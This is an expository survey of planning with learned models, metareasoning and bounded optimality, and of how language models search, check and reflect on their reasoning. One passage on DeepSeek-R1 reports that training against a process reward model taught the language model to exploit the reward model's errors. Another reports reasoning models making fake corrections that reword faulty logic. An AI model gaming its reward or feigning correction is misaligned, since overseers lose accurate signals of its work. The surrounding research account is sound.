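*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) tries to repair models without new experience. A judge compares two imagined sequences of events and picks the more realistic one. The judge is asked about realism because, if asked about success, it might prefer a route that reaches the exit of a maze in three steps by going through a wall. Each comparison carries little information. Even when the judge was a program that knew the true rules, a model learned from scratch needed about a million comparisons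 to reach an accuracy comparable to that of a model trained on 1,000 observed events.

A pessimistic planner avoids plans whose outcomes its model can't predict reliably. A common method is to train an ensemble, a set of models that differ in their random starting settings or training data, and to lower a plan's score where their predictions disagree. A stricter version, MOReL, treats highly uncertain events as dead ends. In the example with one familiar plan worth 1, subtracting two standard deviations from each unfamiliar plan's score protects the planner 87% of the time when it searches 100 unfamiliar plans, but only 26% of the time when it searches 1,000. The penalty therefore has to grow with the number of plans searched. A large penalty also excludes good unfamiliar plans and keeps the agent from learning about them. Some algorithms, such as R-Max, instead seek out uncertain situations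 to explore them, which makes sense if mistakes do little harm.

Another option is to search only near the actions of a policy that already works reasonably well. *Back on Track*, a robotics paper from October 2026, does this because implausible actions take the model outside its training data. According to the paper, this reduces exploitation of the model's errors but does not eliminate it. The restriction also makes the planner unlikely to find a solution very different from what the policy already does.

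Predicting only a few steps ahead limits how much the model's errors compound, but the planner then depends on a value estimate, and the search can exploit errors in that estimate too. Without a good value estimate, the planner can't account for rewards beyond those few steps.

A model can also learn to predict only what matters for decisions, as MuZero's does. Sommer and Schilling prove that accurate prediction alone doesn't guarantee good scores. Many planners score a plan by how close its predicted result is to the goal in the model's internal coordinates. Suppose one goal is 1 unit to the east and another is 2 units to the north. Multiplying all east–west coordinates by ten makes the northern goal closer, but the model predicts exactly as well as before.

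One test of this used a task with two rooms joined by a doorway, where a place just across the wall can be many steps away. The search method was CEM, a common one that samples many plans, keeps the best and samples new ones around them. When plans were scored by internal distance, CEM succeeded in 84% of 25-step tasks and 13% of 100-step tasks. Scoring them by a learned estimate of the number of steps to the goal raised the rates to 100% and 73%. With a different predictive model, the learned estimate did not help on the longer tasks. Training for decisions also ties the model to the goals and policies it trained on, so a search that goes beyond them may find new errors.

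### Whether the model matters more than the search

Two results support the stronger claim that, for most systems that choose actions by predicted results, the quality of the predictive model matters more than the search. Replacing MC-AIXI's tree search with a one-step planner made little difference on most tasks. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the planner searched perfectly but still lost reward by looking too far ahead.

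A hard search has no model errors to exploit when the model is exact. AlphaGo Zero searches with the exact rules of Go, and it plays far better with search than without. In Hamrick and colleagues' tests of MuZero, replacing the learned model with the real simulator barely improved scores, so the learned model was not the main limitation there either.

The answer can depend on the length of the plan, as in Sommer and Schilling's two-room task. With the learned estimate as the score, all three standard search methods succeeded in at least 94% of the 25-step tasks. On the 100-step tasks, they succeeded in between 68% and 73% with one of the predictive models, while RP1 reached 99.3% with the same model and estimate. RP1 simulated only nine plans per decision, compared with 3,000 to 9,000 for the others, so its advantage came from a better search method.

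The claim is therefore most plausible for a planner that has to learn about a broad environment from limited data, as MC-AIXI does. In that case, a better model corrects the scores of the plans the agent already considers and also makes longer searches worthwhile.

### Knowing where the model is weak

Several of these remedies require information about the model's reliability, but the planner itself doesn't always need to have it. Designers can set a short horizon or restrict the search to familiar actions. Jiang and colleagues also used the data to choose the horizon. They learned a model from one part of the data, computed policies with different discount factors, and tested those policies in a model learned from the rest. The resulting loss was close to that of the best fixed discount factor for each amount of data. A planner using this method needs only a general measure of its model's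 reliability.

An ensemble gives more detail by estimating how uncertain the model is about each action in each situation. This estimate is a modest form of self-knowledge, since it concerns the agent's own predictions, but the agent can apply it with a fixed formula, without reasoning about itself.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured how much knowing a model's weak points helps in repairing it. They trained ensembles on a few hundred events in each maze, then gave them 1,600 comparisons of imagined sequences. One version chose the sequences' starting points at random, and the other favoured places where the ensemble disagreed. In 10×10 mazes, accuracy rose from 87.6% to 93.2% with random choice and to 97.2% with targeted choice. In 20×20 mazes, it reached 93.2% with random choice and 94.9% with targeted choice, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both versions used the same type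 of ensemble and the same number of comparisons, so the advantage of targeted choice in the smaller mazes came from using the knowledge of weak points. The experiment did not test whether a planner using the repaired models would earn more reward.

Disagreement between models also reveals only some errors. Models trained on similar data can make the same mistake, and the ensemble then looks certain. A planner that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty still picks the highest of many imperfect scores, so a hard enough search will tend to find plans whose uncertainty the ensemble underestimates.

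## Deciding which computations are worth their cost

A planner that cannot run every useful computation has to choose among them. In metareasoning, it treats each computation as an action that uses resources and may bring a benefit. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014), the idea of choosing computations by how much they are likely to improve a decision dates from 1968, when J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good proposed it independently. Good wanted to use it to control search in chess programs.

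Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general theory between 1988 and 1991. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, they defined the value of a computation as the expected gain from making a better choice, minus the cost of the computing, including any loss from acting later. A planner should keep running whichever computation has the highest value until none has a positive value, and then act.

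### What a computation can gain

Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16. B is worth 8 on average, so a planner that has to choose now should take A. If the planner first works out what B is worth, it can take B if the value is 16 and A if it is 0, for an average of 13. The calculation raises the average by 3, so the planner should do it if the resources required are worth less than 3.

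Now suppose B is worth either 7 or 9. Its average is still 8, and the planner is still unsure which value is right, but A is better in both cases. Working out B's value gains nothing, so the planner should take A immediately.

In general, let $m_a$ be the planner's present estimate of the value of option $a$, and $m'_a$ its estimate after a computation. If the planner acts right after the computation, the computation's value is

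$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a m'_a\right] - \max_a m_a - \text{cost}$$

The first term is the average value of the option that will look best afterwards. This is 13 if B is worth 0 or 16, and 10 if B is worth 7 or 9. The second term is the value of the option that looks best now, which is 10 in both cases.

A planner can therefore go wrong by running whichever computation provides the most information. Tuisov (2026) proves in *Search as Computation Allocation* that this rule can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a planner has to guess how a fair coin landed and whether a bridge has collapsed, and the probability of collapse is 10%. It loses 1 point for a wrong guess about the coin and 100 for a wrong guess about the bridge. Checking the coin provides 1 bit of information and reduces the expected loss by 0.5 points, while checking the bridge provides only about 0.47 bits but reduces the expected loss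 by 10 points.

However, a computation that provides very little information can't be worth much. Tuisov shows that a computation gains at most $L\sqrt{I/2}$, where $L$ is the largest possible loss and $I$ is the information, in nats, that the computation provides about whatever determines the loss (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For example, a computation that provides 0.0002 nats gains at most 1% of the largest possible loss.

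### An Othello program that chose its computations

Russell (2013) used this theory in MGSS2, a program for the board game Othello, described in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a 1990 paper that appeared online in 2013. Most game programs used alpha-beta search, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips positions that cannot affect the result. MGSS2 had no fixed depth. It repeatedly examined the position with the highest expected gain after subtracting a penalty for the computation, and moved when no position was worth examining.

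If a computation concerns a move that doesn't currently look best, its expected gain is

$$\int_{\alpha}^{\infty} p(x)\,(x-\alpha)\,dx$$

Here $\alpha$ is the value of the move that looks best, and $p(x)$ is the probability density of the other move's estimated value after the computation. Only values above $\alpha$ contribute. In the example with A and B, B has a 50% chance of exceeding 10 by 6, which again gives 3.

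MGSS2 and alpha-beta search used the same method to evaluate Othello positions. Against alpha-beta search to a depth of two moves, MGSS2 won 8 of 16 games and examined 9,280 positions to its opponent's 44,866. Against a depth of six, it won 6 of 8 games and examined 76,371 positions to its opponent's 4,640,323. Russell called these results preliminary, and eight games are too few to show which program was stronger. The comparison is also in positions examined rather than time, so it leaves out the work of deciding which position to examine. Russell reduced that work by calculating many of the necessary quantities in advance and using statistics about Othello positions.

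The formula assumes that the program will act right after the next computation. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that this assumption does not hold in general, because it can take several computations to change a decision. Even so, an Othello program based on the assumption soundly beat alpha-beta search.

Suppose B is again worth 0 or 16, but the planner can only run a quick check that gives the right answer 60% of the time. If the check favours B, B's average value rises to 9.6, which is still less than A's 10, so one check alone cannot change the choice and gains nothing. If two independent checks both favour B, its average rises to about 11.1. This happens 26% of the time, so two checks gain about 0.28. If each check reduces the payoff by 0.1, the planner should run the first one and continue if it favours B. A one-step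 rule, which values each check as if it were the last, would not run even the first. David Tolpin and Solomon Shimony point out in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) that the one-step value of a single simulation in tree search is often zero.

### Choosing simulations in tree search

UCT, the search method that MC-AIXI adapts, chooses its simulations by adding an exploration bonus to each action's average result. The formula comes from the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines and keeps whatever they pay. Hay and colleagues argue that choosing simulations is a different problem, because only the move that the planner finally makes matters. The gambler loses money on every pull of a bad machine, whereas simulating a bad move usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one.

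A planner that uses the gambler's formula therefore simulates actions with low estimates too rarely. If one move is already well ahead, the planner keeps simulating it, even though the results are unlikely to change the decision. Bandit formulas also have no rule for when to stop, since the theory assumes an endless series of pulls.

The value of a simulation also depends on the alternatives. Hay and colleagues give an example with three options. Option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and option 3 has a known value. The planner can learn the value of option 1 or option 2, but each value it learns subtracts 0.2 from its total reward.

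- If option 3 is worth 0, learning option 1's value gains 0.25. Learning option 2's value gains nothing if the planner then acts, because option 2 remains the best choice either way.
- If option 3 is worth 1, learning option 1's value still gains 0.25, but learning option 2's value gains 0.375. The planner can now switch to option 3 if option 2 turns out badly.

A different computation becomes the better one even though options 1 and 2 stay the same. This holds even when the calculation includes any later computations. A formula that scores each action without considering the others' values can't reproduce this change.

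Hay and colleagues also proved that the best policy runs, on average, no more computations than the gain from perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example with A and B, the gain from perfect information is 3, so if each computation costs 0.1, the best policy averages at most 30 computations.

On a particular occasion, the best policy may use more computation than the decision is worth. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, but the planner doesn't know which. Whenever the second action's simulated successes and failures are equal in number, the evidence cancels out, and another simulation is worth as much as it was at the start. If the first simulation was worth running, so is the next, regardless of how much computation the planner has already used.

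To avoid stopping too early, Hay and colleagues proposed a "blinkered" policy, which considers running any number of further simulations, but only of one action at a time. They tested it on problems with 25 actions, subtracting a penalty for each simulation from the results. The blinkered policy did much better than the bandit formula behind UCT. It also beat the one-step rule, which soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

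They then tested a related method in the Go program Pachi on a 9×9 board. Their version chose the first move of each simulation by estimating the value of simulating it, and used UCT for the rest because they had no better rule for positions deeper in the tree. When no simulation seemed worth the computing time, the program stopped and saved the unused simulations for later moves. When allotted 10,000 simulations per move, it won up to 64% of its games against ordinary UCT, a lead of about 100 Elo points. That is far less than search itself added to AlphaGo Zero's network.

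Tuisov's 2026 paper, which is theoretical and contains no experiments, derives UCT from the exact value of a simulation by making three simplifications. The first leaves out the value of later simulations. The second measures how a simulation affects the choice at the current point in the tree, rather than the choice of the planner's actual move. The third replaces the expected improvement with an optimistic estimate of each action's value, which produces the exploration bonus. The resulting formula takes little compute, but it doesn't account for how much the available moves differ in value or how likely a discovery deep in the tree is to affect the choice between them.

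A fixed formula can sometimes select the same computation as a full one-step calculation. A* search, a standard method for finding routes, repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest $g + h$, where $g$ is the length so far and $h$ is an estimate of the remaining distance. A common variant uses $g + wh$, where $w$ sets the weight of the estimate. Tuisov proves that extending routes in this variant's order maximises the one-step value of computation under certain assumptions. The planner must already have a complete route, every extension must take the same amount of computation and reveal the best route it leads to, and errors in the estimates must have the same distribution everywhere. Real searches rarely meet these conditions exactly, but the proof shows that a planner could allocate its computation well without estimating the value of individual computations.

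### The regress

Deciding what to compute also takes computation. Suppose that working out B's value gains 3 and uses computation worth 2, but deciding whether to work it out uses computation worth another 1.5. The planner then loses 0.5 overall and would have done better to take A immediately. It could first estimate whether the decision is worth making, but that estimate also takes computation, so the same problem arises again.

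The exact value of a computation is hard to calculate because it depends on every computation the planner might run afterwards. Tuisov notes that finding the optimal allocation of computation is generally as difficult as solving the original search problem.

The simplest way to end the regress is to use a quick rule at some level without calculating whether the rule is worth using. One-step estimates can serve as this rule. They will sometimes choose the wrong computation but can still save more work than they add. In the Go program, the estimate was needed only for the first move of each simulation, so it probably added little work.

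A planner can also learn when to think. Learning a rule for this may take a lot of computation, but the planner can then apply it to thousands of decisions with very little. Hay and colleagues' program did a simple version of this by using calibration games to set its threshold for stopping. The Sokoban network that paced before moving seems to have learned a more complicated rule. Like other learned shortcuts, these rules may fail in unfamiliar situations.

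### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by asking for the best program rather than the best action or the best series of computations. They distinguish four standards of rationality:

- **Perfect rationality.** The agent always takes the action with the highest expected value, given what it has observed. Since choosing takes time, no real agent can do this outside trivial environments.
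- **Calculative rationality.** The agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program could meet this standard and still take $10^{50}$ times too long.
- **Metalevel rationality.** The agent runs the best possible series of computations before each action, but the standard ignores the work of finding that series.
- **Bounded optimality.** The agent runs the program that gets the best results on the machine it has.

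For a machine $M$ and a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$ with known probabilities, the bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that the machine can run and $V$ is the average value of what happens when it runs program $l$. If a program spends too long deciding what to compute, it acts late and its value falls. The definition therefore already includes the cost of metareasoning at every level.

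Some program always meets this standard, because a machine with limited memory can run only a finite number of programs. But that program can be hard to find, because a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian wrote that they could not yet say which of these was best at chess.

They could find the best program for much simpler agents, such as a mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. In one example, an agent has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to come at any time within 10 seconds. When it comes, the agent uses the best answer it has. Running the procedures from shortest to longest earns an average of 0.25, and no other order does better. The 7-second procedure alone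 earns only 0.21, because it has a 30% chance of finishing in time. If the designer knows the deadline, the best program is the best procedure that finishes before it.

None of these programs estimates the value of a computation while it runs, because the designer has already made the comparison. A bounded-optimal planner therefore needs metareasoning only where it improves the planner's results. This weakens the claim that a planner on real hardware must be able to choose its own computations, since a designer who knows which problems the planner will face can sometimes make all the choices in advance.

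Choosing in advance which computations to run is much harder for a general planner. The best program depends on which environments are likely, and it may do badly in others. An exhaustive search for it would take exponential time, as AIXI*tl* does. A general planner will probably have to make some of these choices while it runs, but it can use simple rules to make them.

### When people and language models plan

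People seem to adjust how much they plan to suit the task. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *People Do Not Just Plan, They Plan to Plan*, built a model that weighs a task's rewards against the information processing needed to plan for it. The model predicts how people should plan, and how they should plan their planning, in tasks with different structures. In two experiments, people's reaction times fit the predictions. This evidence is indirect, because people with good habits about when to think could have the same reaction times without working out the value of thinking each time. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) mentions a related proposal that animals improve their behaviour by replaying the memories with the highest computation values.

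An agent based on a language model can write out a plan before it acts, or act immediately. The popular ReAct method makes the agent reason before every action. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is too often, using two text-based tasks. In POGS, the agent moves through a network towards a target but sees only the connections near its position, so it may run into dead ends. Crafter is a survival game inspired by Minecraft, in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights creatures. Its progress depends on how many of 22 achievements it unlocks.

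Paglieri and colleagues first tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct without additional training. Some agents never planned, some planned before every action, and others planned at fixed intervals such as every two, four or eight steps. In both tasks, the agents that planned at intermediate frequencies did best over 100 runs. Those that planned before every action wrote the most text but did worse, so a shortage of computation can't explain their lower scores.

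In POGS, the agents that always planned were also the most likely to return to the place they had left two steps earlier. Paglieri and colleagues think frequent planning made the agents keep changing plans. Agents that never planned also went back often, perhaps because they had no plan to follow.

The researchers define the benefit of a new plan as its expected future reward minus that of the old plan. They weigh this benefit against the text the agent has to write, the delay, and the instability that comes from changing plans too often. Old plans become less useful as the situation changes, so replanning becomes more worthwhile. At each step, the agent decides whether to begin its output with a new plan, without calculating any of these quantities.

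Simply instructing the model to plan when necessary did not work, because it tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in two stages:

1. **Imitation.** The larger model played 1,024 games of Crafter, planning at intervals of between 2 and 12 steps. One copy of the smaller model learned to reproduce both its plans and its actions. Another learned only the actions. The copy that learned the plans made more progress in the game, even though both had learned from the same actions.
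2. **Reinforcement learning.** Both copies then practised Crafter and learned from the rewards. The copy that could plan learned faster and reached difficult achievements more consistently. It also came to plan less often and to write shorter plans.

When Paglieri and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the agent that could plan did worse than the one that could only act. The model needed examples to imitate before practice could teach it to plan usefully.

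None of the agents in this comparison learned to plan at a fixed interval, so the results show that planning helped after suitable training, but not that choosing when to plan was better than planning, for example, every four steps. The Llama models date from 2024, and newer models may be better at following an instruction to plan only when necessary.

The agents' response to penalties suggests that written plans matter less with practice. When Paglieri and colleagues penalised invalid actions, long responses and frequent planning in early experiments, the agents often stopped planning altogether. In a later test, the researchers penalised only the length of the plans. The agents planned less often and more briefly, but their scores hardly changed, even with the larger of two penalties. The researchers suggest that the trained agents had absorbed much of the necessary reasoning into their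 policies, as the Sokoban network may have done.

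## Language models that check and redirect their own reasoning

The agents that Paglieri and colleagues trained could choose when to write a plan. Other language models have learned to check a solution while writing it and to go back if a step looks wrong. A separate program can achieve a similar effect without changing the model, by searching through the steps that the model proposes. Comparing the two approaches helps show how much a planner gains from directing its own reasoning.

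Both methods use a chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. An early mistake usually spoils everything after it. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, only about 11% of its solutions are free of mistakes. Writing complete solutions until one is right takes about 93 steps on average, while noticing each mistake immediately and redoing only that step takes 12.5. Outside search relies on an evaluator to notice mistakes, but a model that directs its own reasoning has to notice them itself.

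### Searching over reasoning steps

Tree search over reasoning steps treats a partial solution like a position in a game and each possible next step like a move. The language model proposes several next steps, an evaluator scores them, and a search program extends the most promising partial solution. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method in which the model also scores the steps it proposes.

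Other systems use a separately trained evaluator. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two types. An outcome reward model scores a finished solution. A process reward model scores a single step by estimating how likely it is to lead to a correct answer, much like the value estimate in AlphaGo Zero. Training a process reward model can take a lot of human work. For a well-known example from 2023, people labelled 800,000 steps.

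The evaluator has to be accurate because its errors compound over the steps, like those of a predictive model. If it picks the right continuation 90% of the time at each of ten steps, and the search never goes back, only 35% of the solutions are correct.

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate the evaluator has to be in practice. They had CodeLlama-13B, a language model for programming, write database queries and short Python programs for school maths problems. Their search repeated these steps:

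1. Take the partial program with the highest score so far.
2. Have the model propose the next line or clause.
3. Have the model complete the program from each proposal, as in a rollout.
4. Score the completed programs, and give each proposal the best score among its completions.
5. Store the extended programs, and stop if one of them is complete.

They compared tree search with re-ranking, in which the model writes a few complete programs and the evaluator picks one. In the first experiment, the evaluator had access to the right answers but reversed its score with a set probability. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the evaluator was right 80% of the time or less. At 90%, it improved sharply and began to overtake re-ranking. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long, mainly because of the rollouts.

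The language models of the time were not good enough evaluators for this. Given one right and one wrong database query, GPT-4-Turbo scored the right one higher about 76% of the time, compared with 94% for the maths programs. Running each program and showing the evaluator the result raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 64% to 89% on the harder of two sets of database tasks. Even so, tree search never beat re-ranking by a statistically significant margin with any real evaluator. With a specially trained evaluator on the harder set, re-ranking solved 23.7% of the tasks and took 16 seconds per task, while tree search solved 21.7% and took 266 seconds.

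Chen and colleagues also examined the tasks that re-ranking solved but tree search did not. In at least half of them, the evaluator had scored a wrong program above a right one. Once the beginning of a wrong program got a high score, the search kept extending it and hardly tried anything else.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models date from 2023, and search did better in some other work from the period. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* cites a 2024 finding by Charlie Snell and colleagues that a model using evaluator-guided search can beat one 14 times as large if the program adapts how it allocates the search. This adaptive approach needed a quarter of the additional compute used by sampling many answers and picking the best.

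### Reinforcement learning on final answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried tree search while developing its reasoning model R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why the attempt failed. The developers modeled their approach on AlphaGo Zero's training loop. They used a tree search guided by a value model to answer training questions, then trained both the language model and the value model on the results.

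One problem was the number of options. A chess player has a few dozen legal moves, but a language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from tens of thousands. The developers limited how many continuations the search could try at each point, but this could leave it stuck with a mediocre solution. The other problem was that the value model had to guide every step, and the developers found it very hard to train one to judge partial solutions precisely. As a result, the cycle did not keep improving the language model as it had improved AlphaGo Zero.

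Process reward models had similar difficulties. The developers found it hard to define a step and to determine whether it was right. Training against a process reward model also taught the language model to exploit the reward model's errors. The developers concluded that tree search can help a finished model answer questions, but that improving a model through its own searches remains a major challenge. They added that their failure does not prove that either approach is incapable of producing good reasoning models.

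A simpler method worked. DeepSeek started with a model that had only learned to predict text, and had it write 16 solutions to each question. A program rewarded a solution if its final answer was right and it followed a basic format. Nothing judged the steps in between. Training then compared each solution's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

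Suppose all 16 solutions follow the format and four are correct. Each correct solution gets an $A_i$ of about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training makes the text of solutions with positive values more likely and the text of the others less likely. If going back to check a step occurs more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones, training makes it more common, even without an instruction to do it.

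The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. Its solutions became much longer, and it began to re-examine earlier steps. In one example, the model squared both sides of an equation and rearranged the result, then wrote "Wait, wait" and started again from the original equation. During training, the combined count of ten words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold.

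The word counts somewhat exaggerate the change, because longer solutions contain more of every word and the list included "but" and "however". "Wait" became common only after about 8,000 training steps, and the developers doubled the maximum length of a solution at step 8,200, so some of the increase may have come from the higher limit.

R1, which DeepSeek trained in several further stages, also adjusts how long it reasons. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, though part of the difference is probably because hard problems have longer solutions. This adjustment is a learned form of metareasoning that does not require the model to calculate the value of each computation.

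### Which models learn to check their work

The same training does not improve every model. DeepSeek's early attempts with two smaller models failed. Their solutions became longer and more repetitive but not more accurate. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated why models respond differently to this training. They trained two models of about three billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4, the player can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

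Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviours in the models' written reasoning, which the same puzzle can illustrate:

- **Verification** is checking a result, such as noting that 30 + 3 − 4 is 29, which is too low.
- **Backtracking** is abandoning an approach that isn't working, such as giving up on sums and trying a product.
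- **Subgoal setting** is dividing the problem into parts, such as deciding to make 8 first.
- **Backward chaining** is reasoning from the target, such as noting that 32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers have to make 8.

Qwen showed all four behaviours much more often than Llama even before the training. Its scores then rose as it verified and backtracked more often, while Llama continued to do little of either. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone cannot establish that the behaviours matter.

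Gandhi and colleagues therefore gave Llama examples to imitate before its reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, had written them to display particular behaviours. With examples that included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's score. Examples that reached wrong answers worked just as well, provided they showed the same behaviours. When the examples contained only placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%. Llama also caught up with Qwen after further training on mathematical web pages that the researchers had selected and adapted to emphasise the four behaviours.

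The placeholder test shows that longer outputs alone are not enough. It is less clear that these four behaviours are the right list, because the placeholder text contained no reasoning, and Claude's examples may have helped in other ways. When Llama had learned all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but reduced the other two. The experiments cover only small models and one game.

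Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if the model already produces it in some successful attempts. This may be why Paglieri and colleagues' agents needed examples of planning before practice helped them. Training can also remove the written form of a behaviour while keeping its function. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

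### How often written reflection changes an answer

A model may write that it is checking its work without correcting anything. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what models do after reaching an answer but before they stop reasoning. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. A language model marked each line that gave a possible answer, and a program checked whether the answer was right. People reviewed 426 of these markings and judged 94% correct.

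Kang and colleagues counted the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more often on easy problems than on hard ones, although checking is usually more useful when an answer is less certain.

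These percentages are weak evidence of how well the models check, because a good check of a right answer can only confirm it. Removing the checks is more informative. The researchers trained a small network to detect the first candidate answer, then stopped the reasoning model Qwen3-8B as soon as one appeared.

| Problem set | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy when stopped at the first answer | Tokens saved |
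|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 49.4% |
| AMC | 93.0% | 90.0% | 36.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 28.7% |
| Olympiad Bench | 80.2% | 76.9% | 28.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% | 23.2% |
| Average | 84.7% | 80.9% | 29.9% |

Kang and colleagues call the average loss of 3.8 points modest, but on Math500, stopping early more than doubled the share of wrong answers, from 2.6% to 5.6%. They trained another small network to predict which problems would benefit from more checking, and let the model continue to its third candidate answer on those problems. This reduced the average loss to 2.9 points while still saving 24.5% of the tokens.

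Reflections were more useful as training material. The researchers took correct solutions that repeated the right answer many times and made six versions, cutting the solutions off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then trained two ordinary language models on each version, always with 28 million tokens. The models trained on the longest version scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest, even though the longest version covered only about half as many problems. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from more accurate first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Repeated checks may help by exposing the model to several ways of solving the same problem.

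Examples of successful correction did not teach the models to correct themselves. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training solutions in which a reflection had fixed a wrong answer, from none to all. Whatever the share, the next candidate after a wrong answer was right only about 4% to 6% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy mainly by improving first answers. The researchers tested two models before and after this training, and first answers accounted for gains of 4.6 and 7.7 points, while reflections accounted for 0.3 and 0.1.

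This does not contradict the Countdown results, because the study counts only what a model does after its first answer as reflection. If a model abandons two approaches and reaches its first answer with a third, that answer counts as a first try. Most of the backtracking in Countdown would come before a first answer, so the study would not count it as reflection. The study therefore shows that models gain little from rechecking a finished answer, but it does not measure how much they gain from changing direction before reaching one.

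d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked at such changes of direction directly. In more than a million reasoning texts, they found that models rarely changed strategy partway through, did not do so more often as training progressed, and seldom improved their accuracy by doing it. When the researchers triggered a change themselves at moments when the model was very uncertain, accuracy reliably improved. The models could apparently benefit from reconsidering but did not do it at the right times.

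Asking a model to reflect has similarly mixed effects. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that reflection generally helped when most of the model's sampled answers were wrong, but often hurt when half or more were right. This is partly expected, because when a model is usually right, changing its answer is more likely to replace a correct one.

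A correction also has to start at or before the mistake. If the mistake is in step 2 and the model redoes only steps 6 to 10, the answer will still be wrong. A central assumption of the theory of reflection in *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) is that the model can locate early mistakes. In a test with one mistake planted in each piece of arithmetic or algebra, a small Qwen model found the exact step in a substantial share of cases and sometimes picked a later one. Mistakes that models make themselves may be harder to find. *FoE* (2026) reports that reasoning models fix very few of their own errors through reflection. After their first solution, they more often make fake corrections, which change the wording but keep the faulty logic.

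Counting reflective phrases doesn't show whether reflection helps. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found that wrong AIME answers contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" than right ones, but hard problems could cause both the hesitation and the errors. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) trained a model on mistakes and treats its phrases as evidence that it recovers better from errors. The model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 for a model trained in a more standard way, but these counts don't show how often either model then fixed the error.

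### Outside search or longer reasoning

Longer reasoning has produced the most striking gains, but outside search, such as taking the most common of several answers, can add to them. R1 solved 61.8% of a set of competition problems from 2024, using 8,793 tokens on average. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers barely helped, although it used more tokens in total than R1. This is not a clean comparison, because the two models differ in much more than how they reason. Voting did help R1, whose AIME score rose from 79.8% to 86.7% when the most common of 64 answers was used.

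*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared models that backtrack within one long solution with models that write many independent solutions and keep the best. With equal compute, the better method depends on the task. Backtracking did better on Sudoku but worse on Countdown. Qin and colleagues suggest that training on fixed examples of search can lock a model into a poor strategy, and that making a model write out every step can discourage it from reasoning without writing. Gandhi and colleagues' models also learned by imitating examples, but they were then trained with rewards and could change how they searched.

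Solving hard problems through independent attempts takes a lot of compute. A model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts has an 88% chance of at least one right answer in 20 attempts, but one that succeeds in only 0.1% needs about 2,100 attempts for the same chance. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) therefore argues that further progress requires more compute for each answer.

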